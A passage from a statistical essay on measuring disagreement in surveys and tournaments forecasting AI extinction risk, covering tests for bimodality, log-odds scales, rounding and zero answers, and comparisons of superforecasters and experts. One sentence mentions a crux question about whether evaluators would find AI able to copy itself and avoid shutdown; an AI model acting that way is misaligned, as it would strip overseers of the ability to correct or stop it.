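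The original test also can't count peaks beyond the first. *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections* (2018) extends it by splitting the sorted data at the low points between the supposed peaks and calculating the dip of each part.

### Silverman's test

Bernard Silverman proposed a test in 1981 based on the critical bandwidth, the smallest bandwidth at which the smoothed answers have only one peak. If removing the second peak takes a lot of smoothing, that peak is probably real.

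To judge whether the answers need unusually heavy smoothing to show a single peak, the analyst treats the smoothed single-peaked curve as the true population. The analyst draws several hundred samples from it, rescales them to have the same variance as the original answers, and finds the critical bandwidth of each. The p-value is the share of samples that need at least as much smoothing as the real data. The same procedure can test for two peaks against three or more, and so on.

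Silverman's test is also too conservative. In the simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, the test at the 5% level falsely rejected a single peak in fewer than 1% of samples. Peter Hall and Matthew York proved in 2001 that the resampling does not give correct p-values even in large samples, and devised a correction for the case of one peak. The correction requires the analyst to choose in advance the interval to search for peaks, which is easy for probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1.

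The correction matters most for small camps. One of the simulated distributions had a large peak and a small one. With 200 answers and a 5% significance level, the dip test never detected the small peak, Silverman's original test detected it in 37% of samples, and the corrected version detected it in all of them.

A weakness of the critical bandwidth is that one outlier can raise it as much as a camp of five people can. Two equal bell curves merge when their standard deviation reaches half the distance between them, so the split panel's critical bandwidth is 10 points. The dissenter panel's is 10.1, because the lone answer of 50% is so far from the others.

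### The bimodality coefficient

A third measure needs only the skewness and the kurtosis of the answers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a few answers are very far out and low when answers lie at two opposite ends. In large samples the bimodality coefficient is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient equals 5/9, or about 0.556, for a uniform distribution, and users commonly take higher values as a sign of two peaks. According to Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, it first appeared in a software manual under the heading "Miscellaneous Formulas". The coefficient has no known probability distribution, so researchers can't properly calculate a p-value for it.

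A bigger problem is that skewness raises the coefficient whether or not there is a second peak. Pfister and colleagues constructed four sets of 100 values to show this. One strongly skewed set with a single clear peak scored above 5/9, and higher than a similar set with two peaks. The second peak made that set less skewed, which lowered its score. Pfister and colleagues recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test, and looking at the histogram when the two conflict.

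### Distance from unimodality

For ratings on a short scale, a simpler measure, the normalized distance from unimodality, can be computed directly from the histogram. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use it to study people who rate online comments for hate speech. In a single-peaked histogram, the bars never get taller as you move away from the tallest one. The measure is the largest such rise from one bar to the next, divided by the height of the tallest bar. It is 0 if there is no rise and 1 if an empty bar is followed directly by one as tall as the tallest.

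The table applies all four measures to the three imaginary panels, which have the same mean and standard deviation.

| | Split panel | Dissenter panel | Even panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Critical bandwidth | 10.0 points | 10.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Bimodality coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| The same, with small-sample correction | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Distance from unimodality, 5-point bins | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

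The dissenter's answer counts as only a minor irregularity under the dip and the distance from unimodality, but as a peak under the other measures. With the small-sample correction that Pfister and colleagues recommend, the coefficient ranks the dissenter panel as more bimodal than the split panel. Without the correction, the even panel scores 0.563, just above the threshold, although it has no peaks. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* contains a similar case, in which six evenly spaced opinions score 0.58.

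The even panel gets 0.50 in the last row because two of the bins happen to contain two people while the rest contain one. Chance differences like this matter less with more respondents. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that about 20 raters per comment were enough for reliable results in their application, which compares groups of raters.

### Two curves that fit the survey

The 2023 survey's published mean and standard deviation are enough to show how badly the coefficient can mislead. The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape. For a mean of 0.162 and a standard deviation of 0.23,

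a + b = 0.162 × 0.838 / 0.23² − 1 = 1.566

Multiplying this sum by the mean gives a = 0.254, and the remainder is b = 1.313. Because a is below 1 and b is above 1, the curve has one peak, at zero, and falls all the way to 100%. Its skewness is 1.65 and its kurtosis is 4.87, so its bimodality coefficient is (1.65² + 1)/4.87, or 0.76.

This calculation is about a curve, and the coefficient for the researchers' actual answers would differ somewhat. But it shows that a high coefficient would not be evidence of camps in data this skewed. Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2024), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, simulated opinions on social media and got coefficients of 0.892 for a network of Brexit discussions and 0.623 for one about vaccines. They concluded that opinions were polarized in both, although the second score is lower than that of the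 single-peaked beta curve. *The Affective Ising Model*, a study of people's moods, handles the problem better by treating a high coefficient only as a hint and also checking whether a model fitted to the data has several peaks.

The beta curve also roughly reproduces survey figures that were not used to choose it. Its median is 4.6%, compared with 5% in the survey, and both have a 95% quantile of 70%. This match does not by itself show that the researchers form a single group.

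However, a curve with two peaks fits about as well. Suppose three quarters of researchers are sceptics, whose answers are most concentrated at zero and average 5% (an exponential distribution). The other quarter are worried, and their answers form a broad, symmetrical hump around 50% (a beta distribution with a = b = 2). The combined density falls from a peak at zero to a low at about 31%, then rises slightly to a second peak near 50%.

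| | Survey | One-peaked curve | Two-camp curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.2% | 16.3% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 23 points | 22.9 points |
| Median | 5% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Interquartile range | 19 points | 23 points | 16 points |
| 95% quantile | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Share at 10% or more | 47% | 39% | 34% |

Neither curve fits perfectly, as both put too few researchers at 10% or more. This is partly because they don't allow for the many who may have rounded 8% or 9% up to 10%. An analyst can't tell from the summary figures which curve is better, even though it would matter if a quarter of the field formed a worried camp. That would take the individual answers, and the analyst would still have to choose a scale and account for the rounding.

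### Peaks on the log-odds scale

The location of a peak depends on the scale, because density means answers per unit of distance. On the ordinary scale, 61% of the one-peaked beta curve lies between 0% and 10%, 11% lies between 10% and 20%, and 7% lies between 20% and 30%. On the log-odds scale, equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. The shares for steps of a factor of ten are:

| Odds of catastrophe | Probability | Share of the curve |
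|---|---|---|
| 1:10,000 to 1:1,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 8% |
| 1:1,000 to 1:100 | 0.1% to 1% | 15% |
| 1:100 to 1:10 | 1% to 9% | 25% |
| 1:10 to 1:1 | 9% to 50% | 29% |
| 1:1 to 10:1 | 50% to 91% | 10% |

Plotting the same opinions in log-odds moves the peak from zero risk to 16.2%, or roughly one chance in six. Changing to log-odds multiplies the density by p(1−p), which makes it proportional to p^a × (1−p)^b. This is highest at a/(a+b), which is the mean of any beta curve.

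A change of scale can also alter the number of peaks, so a claim that experts are bimodal is incomplete without the scale. A beta curve with a and b both below 1 has peaks at 0% and 100% on the ordinary scale, but only one peak on the log-odds scale. The dip and the critical bandwidth change too. Quantiles don't have this problem, since the median researcher is the same person on both scales.

Answers of exactly 0% make this problem worse. If an analyst replaces them with 0.01%, they form a cluster two factors of ten below the answers of 1% and will look like a separate camp. Replacing them with 0.5% puts them next to the answers of 1%, and the apparent camp may disappear.

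### False peaks from round numbers

Rounding can give the answers several peaks even when the underlying opinions have only one. Suppose researchers' true opinions follow the one-peaked beta curve, but everyone reports the nearest of seven round numbers.

| Reported answer | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers | 28.6% | 16.4% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 3.9% |

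The shares fall until 10% and then rise at 20%, because everyone whose opinion lies between 15% and 35% chooses 20%. On an ordinary axis, each of the seven values appears as a spike with nothing on either side. The people who chose 50% have opinions spread thinly from 35% to 75%, though a reader of the histogram might mistake them for a camp.

The dip test would very probably reject a single peak in the real ESPAI answers for this reason alone, even if the opinions behind them had only one. A single-peaked curve can jump at only one value, so if there are two heaps, the dip is at least half the size of the smaller one. The three extinction questions together have 2,637 answers. At least 5% of these answers are exactly 5%. At least 2.5% are exactly 0%, because half of the answers come from the general question, whose 5% quantile is 0%. The dip is therefore at least half of 2.5%, or 0.0125.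 The threshold for rejection at the 5% level is 0.037 for 200 answers. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, to about 0.010 for 2,637 answers, which is less than the dip.

Large samples make this worse, because the heaps stay the same size while the threshold shrinks. *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardized version of the dip with one threshold for all sample sizes and a correction for very large samples. This makes results from different surveys easier to compare, but rounding is a separate problem.

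There are several ways to reduce the effect of rounding, and all have a cost:

- **More smoothing.** A wide enough bandwidth merges neighbouring heaps. But two equal heaps at 20% and 50% merge only at a bandwidth of 15 points, which would also merge two real camps at 10% and 30%.
- **Wider bins.** For the seven rounded answers above, the distance from unimodality is 0.52 with bins of 1 percentage point, 0.25 with bins of 10 points and 0.06 with bins of 20 points. The analyst should fix the bins before looking at the answers, since the choice can produce almost any conclusion.
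- **Rounded comparison samples.** An analyst can draw samples from a single-peaked curve, round them as respondents seem to have done, and compare their dips with the observed one. This is the most direct solution, but it requires a guess about how people round.

### Spread and peaks in 155 countries

*What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026), the largest comparison of spread and bimodality, has a similar problem. It combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries to estimate each person's position on five scales of political attitudes. It measured each country's spread by the standard deviation of these positions and its bimodality by the dip.

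The two measures rank countries differently. On social liberalism, which covers attitudes to issues such as abortion and immigration, the rank correlation across 137 countries was −0.31, so countries with more spread tended to have slightly smaller dips. On the other four scales, the correlation ranged from −0.25 to +0.44. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that spread and bimodality are separate properties, and that researchers should not treat either as a measure of polarization in general.

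Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the dips are unreliable. Many people answered only a few questions on each scale, so their estimated positions could take only a limited number of values, and the dip picks up the gaps between these values. On social liberalism, the dip had a correlation of −0.71 with the number of questions people in a country typically answered. Ibrahim and colleagues then replaced each position with random draws that reflected its uncertainty. This filled the gaps but blurred the distributions, most of all where people had answered few questions, and the correlation became +0.25. The two versions of the dip had a correlation of only 0.21 with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore decline to interpret any ranking of countries by bimodality.

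They argue that their main conclusion still holds because neither version ranks countries the way spread does. With the random draws, the correlation between spread and bimodality was −0.49. This is weak support, since a measure that agrees so poorly with another version of itself could hardly agree well with anything else. The imaginary panels are stronger evidence, because all three have a standard deviation of 10 points, but one has the largest possible dip and the other two have the smallest.

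### What "multimodal" can mean for the extinction answers

If someone runs a peak test on the ESPAI data and finds several peaks, there are at least three possible explanations.

The peaks may come from many people giving the same round numbers. Such peaks are real features of the answers but weak evidence of how opinions are grouped. A peak at 50% is especially hard to interpret, because some people may say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

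There may also be a separate peak at 0%. Some researchers who answer 0% may believe that the catastrophe is impossible, which would set them apart from colleagues who consider it unlikely. Others may have rounded down a tiny probability. Asking for odds instead of percentages would help separate these two groups, since "1 in 100,000" is as easy to write as "1 in 10".

Finally, the researchers may belong to real camps, with different beliefs about how AI will develop or how easily people could control it. If so, their answers to other questions should also divide. The public data would allow a partial check, because nearly everyone also answered the question about long-run outcomes. If the people who answered 50% on extinction also gave high probabilities to an extremely bad outcome, rounding alone would not explain their answers well. This would not prove that there are two camps, since people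 spread evenly from sceptical to worried would also give consistent answers. A shortage of people in between on several questions at once would be stronger evidence. Clustering and mixture models (models that treat a population as a blend of several groups) can help test for this.

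## Superforecasters and AI experts: estimates that differ by factors of billions

The ESPAI answers can't show how far apart the sceptics are. A 2022 forecasting tournament shows the low end better, because many participants entered probabilities far below 1%.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters earned that record mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within two years, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to forecasts about the end of the century.

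Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how well they predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes a weakness in this scoring method. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

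On the AI question, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| By the year | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 points |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 points |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 points |

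The ratio between the two medians is smaller for later dates, but the gap in percentage points is larger. Both groups gave lower numbers than the ESPAI median of 5%, but the ESPAI question also covered severe disempowerment and had no deadline.

Participants worked in teams and had months to persuade one another. Few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and feedback often took more than a week.

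### Spread on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, half of the superforecasters' answers for 2100 clump together between 0% and 0.38%. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, and the 2026 article that preceded it both plotted the raw answers on a logarithmic scale to show the differences within that clump.

The method is to take the base-10 logarithm of each probability, so that 1% becomes −2 and one in a million becomes −6. A difference of 1 is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The usual measures of spread then apply to the logarithms:

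- The logarithmic interquartile range is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the logarithms. If those quantiles are 0.001% and 1%, it is −2 − (−5) = 3, so the upper quantile is a thousand times the lower one. In percentage points, the same range is just under 1.
- The logarithmic standard deviation is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If it is 2 and the logarithms follow a bell curve, about 68% of people are within a factor of 100 of the geometric mean, which is the average taken on the logarithmic scale.

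For small probabilities, the logarithmic scale is almost the same as the log-odds scale, but it compresses differences between high probabilities. The distance from 50% to 99% is only 0.3 on the logarithmic scale and 2.0 in log-odds, so a group of very worried people will look more united on the logarithmic scale.

The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, a span of eleven orders of magnitude. More than eight of those orders of magnitude lie below the group's median, within the clump of low estimates. The 29 AI experts' estimates were less scattered. Two were far below the rest, and the others were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

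The AI experts disagreed much more about the near future. Their estimates for 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The superforecasters' logarithmic interquartile range was also wider for 2030 than for 2100. titotal is unsure why. One possible reason is that extinction by 2030 requires dangerous AI to arrive within a few years, and people can differ enormously about how unlikely that is, whereas many of them expect very capable AI to exist by 2100. The limit of 100% may also contribute, because high long-range estimates have little room to rise.

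Forecasters who break a risk into steps can also reach very different answers without disagreeing much on any one step. Suppose that extinction requires six things to happen. A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance gets 1.6%, and one who gives each a 10% chance gets one in a million. They differ by a factor of five at each step and more than 15,000 at the end. titotal points out that multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, so we should expect answers to spread over several orders of magnitude. The method can also mislead if the steps are not independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver multiplied a series of 50% chances and concluded that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the later ones.

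Some of the most extreme answers may be mistakes. One participant recalled people who gave a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 humans will ever live. A single careless answer at the low end could have stretched the superforecasters' range by several orders of magnitude.

### Answers of exactly zero

Some participants answered exactly 0%, which has no logarithm. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100 from participants of all kinds. Seven of the answers were zero, and six of those came from superforecasters.

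Grilo left out the estimates of zero and converted the rest to annual risks. In terms of risk by 2100, the 5% quantile is about one in a million, the median is 1% and the 95% quantile is 37%. The 95% quantile is about 390,000 times the 5% quantile, a difference of 5.6 orders of magnitude. Grilo's own figure of 489,000 is the ratio for annual risk. If the logarithms of the estimates followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

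The estimate of 1.7 excludes the seven zeros. Including them can change it greatly, depending on the value an analyst substitutes for them. The table adds them back using the law of total variance.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Logarithmic standard deviation | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.7 | 0.43% |
| Replaced by 1 in a million | 1.8 | 0.30% |
| Replaced by 1 in a trillion | 2.6 | 0.16% |
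| Replaced by 1 in a quadrillion | 3.1 | 0.12% |

The last row uses the value titotal chose for drawing the charts. Replacing the answers of seven people out of 163 can nearly double the standard deviation, and the data give no reason to prefer one replacement over another.

Quantiles are less sensitive to how zeros are treated. With 88 superforecasters, the 25% quantile is roughly the 22nd answer from the bottom. The six zeros stay at the bottom whatever small positive number replaces them, so the logarithmic interquartile range stays the same. Deleting them can change the range, because the 25% quantile moves up four or five places. Zeros also affect quantiles further out. More than 5% of superforecasters answered zero, so their 5% quantile is zero, which is infinitely far from any positive quantile on a logarithmic scale.

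titotal left the zeros out of the standard deviations but kept them in the interquartile ranges, and warns that the standard deviations may be too low as a result. Grilo dropped them on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident of humanity's survival, but supposes that these forecasters really meant an astronomically low risk. If so, dropping them removes the most extreme sceptics and makes the group look more united than it is.

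### What "experts against superforecasters" hides

The medians for 2100, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the differences within each group. A rough calculation with the law of total variance, for groups of 88 and 29, puts only about 5% of the variance in the logarithms between the groups. It takes 0.9 as the distance between the group means and 1.7 as the standard deviation of all the non-zero answers. The means may be further apart than the medians, since a few tiny answers pull the superforecasters' mean down, but even at twice the distance the share would be only about a fifth.

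Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates overlap a lot. The highest superforecaster estimate was far above the AI experts' median. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, had a median of 0.24%, so at least three AI experts were below the median superforecaster. The sixteen superforecasters with the best scores had a median of 0.088%. In both groups, people with better scores tended to see less risk, a pattern that can't be found by comparing the two groups' medians.

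The two groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. If experts who saw little risk lost interest sooner, those who stayed would be more worried on average than the group that signed up, but there are no figures on why people left.

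People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, or from how willing they are to write down very small numbers, rather than from what they know about AI.

A survey after the tournament tested how much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been 0.225% and the AI experts' 2%. When they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their medians for human extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%. The ratio fell from about nine to six, so disagreement about arrival explains only some of the gap. Extending the extinction forecast to 2200 brought the medians to 3%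 and 7%, about a factor of two apart.

The two groups were closer still on how to allocate resources. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The only exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters imagined spending $50 billion in a world with no existing safety work and put nuclear risk first and AI second.

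The two groups' accuracy so far also does not settle which one to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

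### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can affect estimates far more than the respondent's profession does. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who, when asked for percentages, gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. They included a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin flip, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and for AI to 1 in 30 million. (titotal sets the second figure against the original 5%, but it is the answer for AI alone.)

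| Outcome by 2100 | Asked in percentages | Asked in odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for 2100 differ by a factor of eight.

titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. The examples could pull answers down, but percentages could equally pull them up, since people mostly meet percentages between 1 and 100. A mistaken idea of humility could do the same. Someone who knows little about supervolcanoes might feel that anything below 5% would be overconfident, although the geological estimate for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years is about 1 in 14,000. So the lower answers are not necessarily the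 better ones.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested testing them separately, for instance by giving the same rare events as percentages, or by asking for odds with only common events as examples.

It is also unknown how far the effect applies to experts. An institute employee, commenting personally, thought it was probably smaller for experts, because most already had considered views, and smaller for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a factor of several hundred. Tournament participants may also have been anchored by their background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% suggests that many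 of them resisted this number, if it influenced them at all.

### AI safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026, before the summit, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

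| Group | Median by 2100, from any cause |
|---|---|
| College graduates, asked in odds | 1 in 15 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% |
| College graduates, asked in percentages | 5% |
| Tournament experts | 6% |
| AI safety leaders (including disempowerment) | 25% |

The choice of group largely determines the median. Even the leaders' most optimistic respondent, at 5%, was well above the median superforecaster.

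Much of the gap comes from selection. People who conclude that the risk is tiny rarely build a career on reducing it, and are unlikely to attend such a meeting. One critic objected that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of views, and gave them memos advocating some of those views before the poll. The organisers agreed that the group was selected, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

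The wording also contributed to the gap. Some respondents distinguished between extinction and disempowerment in their comments, and one put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The table therefore probably overstates how far the leaders are from the other groups on extinction alone, though it is impossible to know by how much.

Selection affects the spread as well as the median. The leaders' standard deviation was 24.2 points, slightly more than the 23 points for the AI researchers in ESPAI. But their highest answer was only 19 times their lowest, or 361 times in odds, compared with a factor of 100 billion for the superforecasters. A group that excludes confident sceptics can differ widely in percentage points and still leave out nearly all the disagreement at the low end.

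### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

In April and May 2023, the institute followed up the tournament with a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

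Skeptics and concerned participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Difference | Ratio |
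|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 points | 250 |
| After | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 167 |

In percentage points, almost all the movement was on the concerned side, and the gap narrowed by 20%. On the log-odds scale, the movement was more even, with the concerned median moving by 0.12 and the skeptics' by 0.08, and the gap narrowed by only 8%. The debate did not cause all of this convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

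Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions with an answer due by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

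A question can be informative even if it is expected to narrow a disagreement only slightly. Suppose a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that a test will find the dangerous capability. If it does, they will move to 45% and 3%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0.5%. Their gap would be 42 points in the first case and 19.5 in the second. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 24 points, the same as the starting gap. When both sides agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap can't shrink unless some answer would make the skeptic more worried than the concerned forecaster. A crux narrows the gap in expectation mainly when the two sides assign different probabilities to the answers.

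Rosenberg and colleagues found more agreement about the distant future. Both groups thought that AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100 (a median probability of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. This suggests that they disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous, although the longer period and the wider set of disasters could each have narrowed the gap.

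The study can show what two opposed groups disagree about and how hard it is for them to persuade each other. It can't show that AI forecasters in general form two camps, because the recruiters created the gap when they chose the participants. For example, a single-peaked beta curve roughly fits the ESPAI answers, with about 18% of the curve below 0.1% and about 28% above 20%. Recruiting eleven people from each end would produce two tight groups far apart on the log-odds scale with nobody between them, even though the other 54% of the population lies in that gap. To find out whether camps exist, researchers need to check whether answers fall into groups in a sample that they did not select by its answers.

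## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: splitting disagreement by scenario

Two people may disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, or because they disagree about how dangerous a given speed would be. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can help separate these disagreements because its participants give forecasts that assume a particular rate of progress.

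The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel monthly until 2028. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within individual forecasts each made up about half of the total variation in the first three waves. Profession explained little of the disagreement. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20.

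### The ninth wave

In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

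| By the year | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

The scenarios cover AI progress only up to 2030, so the 2% forecast for 2100 includes worlds in which AI becomes very capable in the seventy years after that, not only worlds in which it stays weak.

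The text of the institute's summary gives no quantiles for these answers. The 10% could be the middle of answers that are tightly clustered or that range from one in a million to near certainty. The summary gives quantiles for some other questions, but they describe the experts' uncertainty rather than their disagreement. For example, the median expert sees a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those dates could be the same even if every expert had given identical answers.

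### Speed and danger

A forecaster's overall estimate combines beliefs about speed and danger:

overall risk = chance of rapid progress × risk if progress is rapid + chance of slower progress × risk if progress is slower

Suppose two forecasters give these answers:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slower | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
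| Forecaster B | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.3% |

Their overall estimates differ by 4.7 points. Rapid progress adds 8 points to the risk for A and 3 for B, an average of 5.5. Their chances of rapid progress differ by 40 points, so speed accounts for 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2 points of the difference. They differ about the risk by 6 points if progress is rapid and by 1 point if it is slower. Their average chance of rapid progress is 30%, so weighting these differences by 30% and 70% shows that danger accounts for the other 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 points.

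The split matters because we will find out fairly soon how fast AI advances. A and B will differ by only 1 point if progress is slower, but by 6 points if it is rapid. That is more than they differ now, even though they will no longer disagree about speed.

People can also reach the same overall estimate for different reasons. Someone who gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, but puts the risk at 42% if it happens and 2% otherwise, has the same overall estimate as A.

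An analyst can only make this split with each person's scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts, so the medians from the ninth wave are not enough. The conditional forecasts also don't isolate the effect of faster progress, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, such as its politics. The institute claims only that the scenarios "partially" identify the added risk.

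### The five-fold rise

The institute concludes from the medians that moving from slow to rapid progress implies a five-fold increase in risk. But 10% divided by 2% is the ratio of two medians, which can differ greatly from the increase that a typical expert expects. Suppose there are only three experts:

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
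| Expert 2 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Median of the column | 2% | 10% | 1 |

The median answer is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but two of the three experts give no higher answer for the rapid scenario, and the median of the individual ratios is 1. The slow median is expert 2's answer, and the rapid median is expert 1's.

A larger panel doesn't remove the problem. If 100 experts answer 1% in both scenarios, another 100 answer 20% in both, and one answers 2% in the first and 10% in the second, the median still rises from 2% to 10%. This pattern requires two camps with almost nobody between them, but without quantiles a reader can't rule it out.

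Knowing just the share of experts who answered 10% or more under slow progress would help. If it were 20%, then at least another 30% must have moved to 10% or more under rapid progress, because the median there is 10%, which means at least half the experts gave an answer that high.

Averages avoid this problem. The difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences, which is 3 points for the three experts. The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios, here about 2.2, provided nobody answers zero. The simplest solution is to calculate each expert's ratio and publish the median and quartiles of those ratios.

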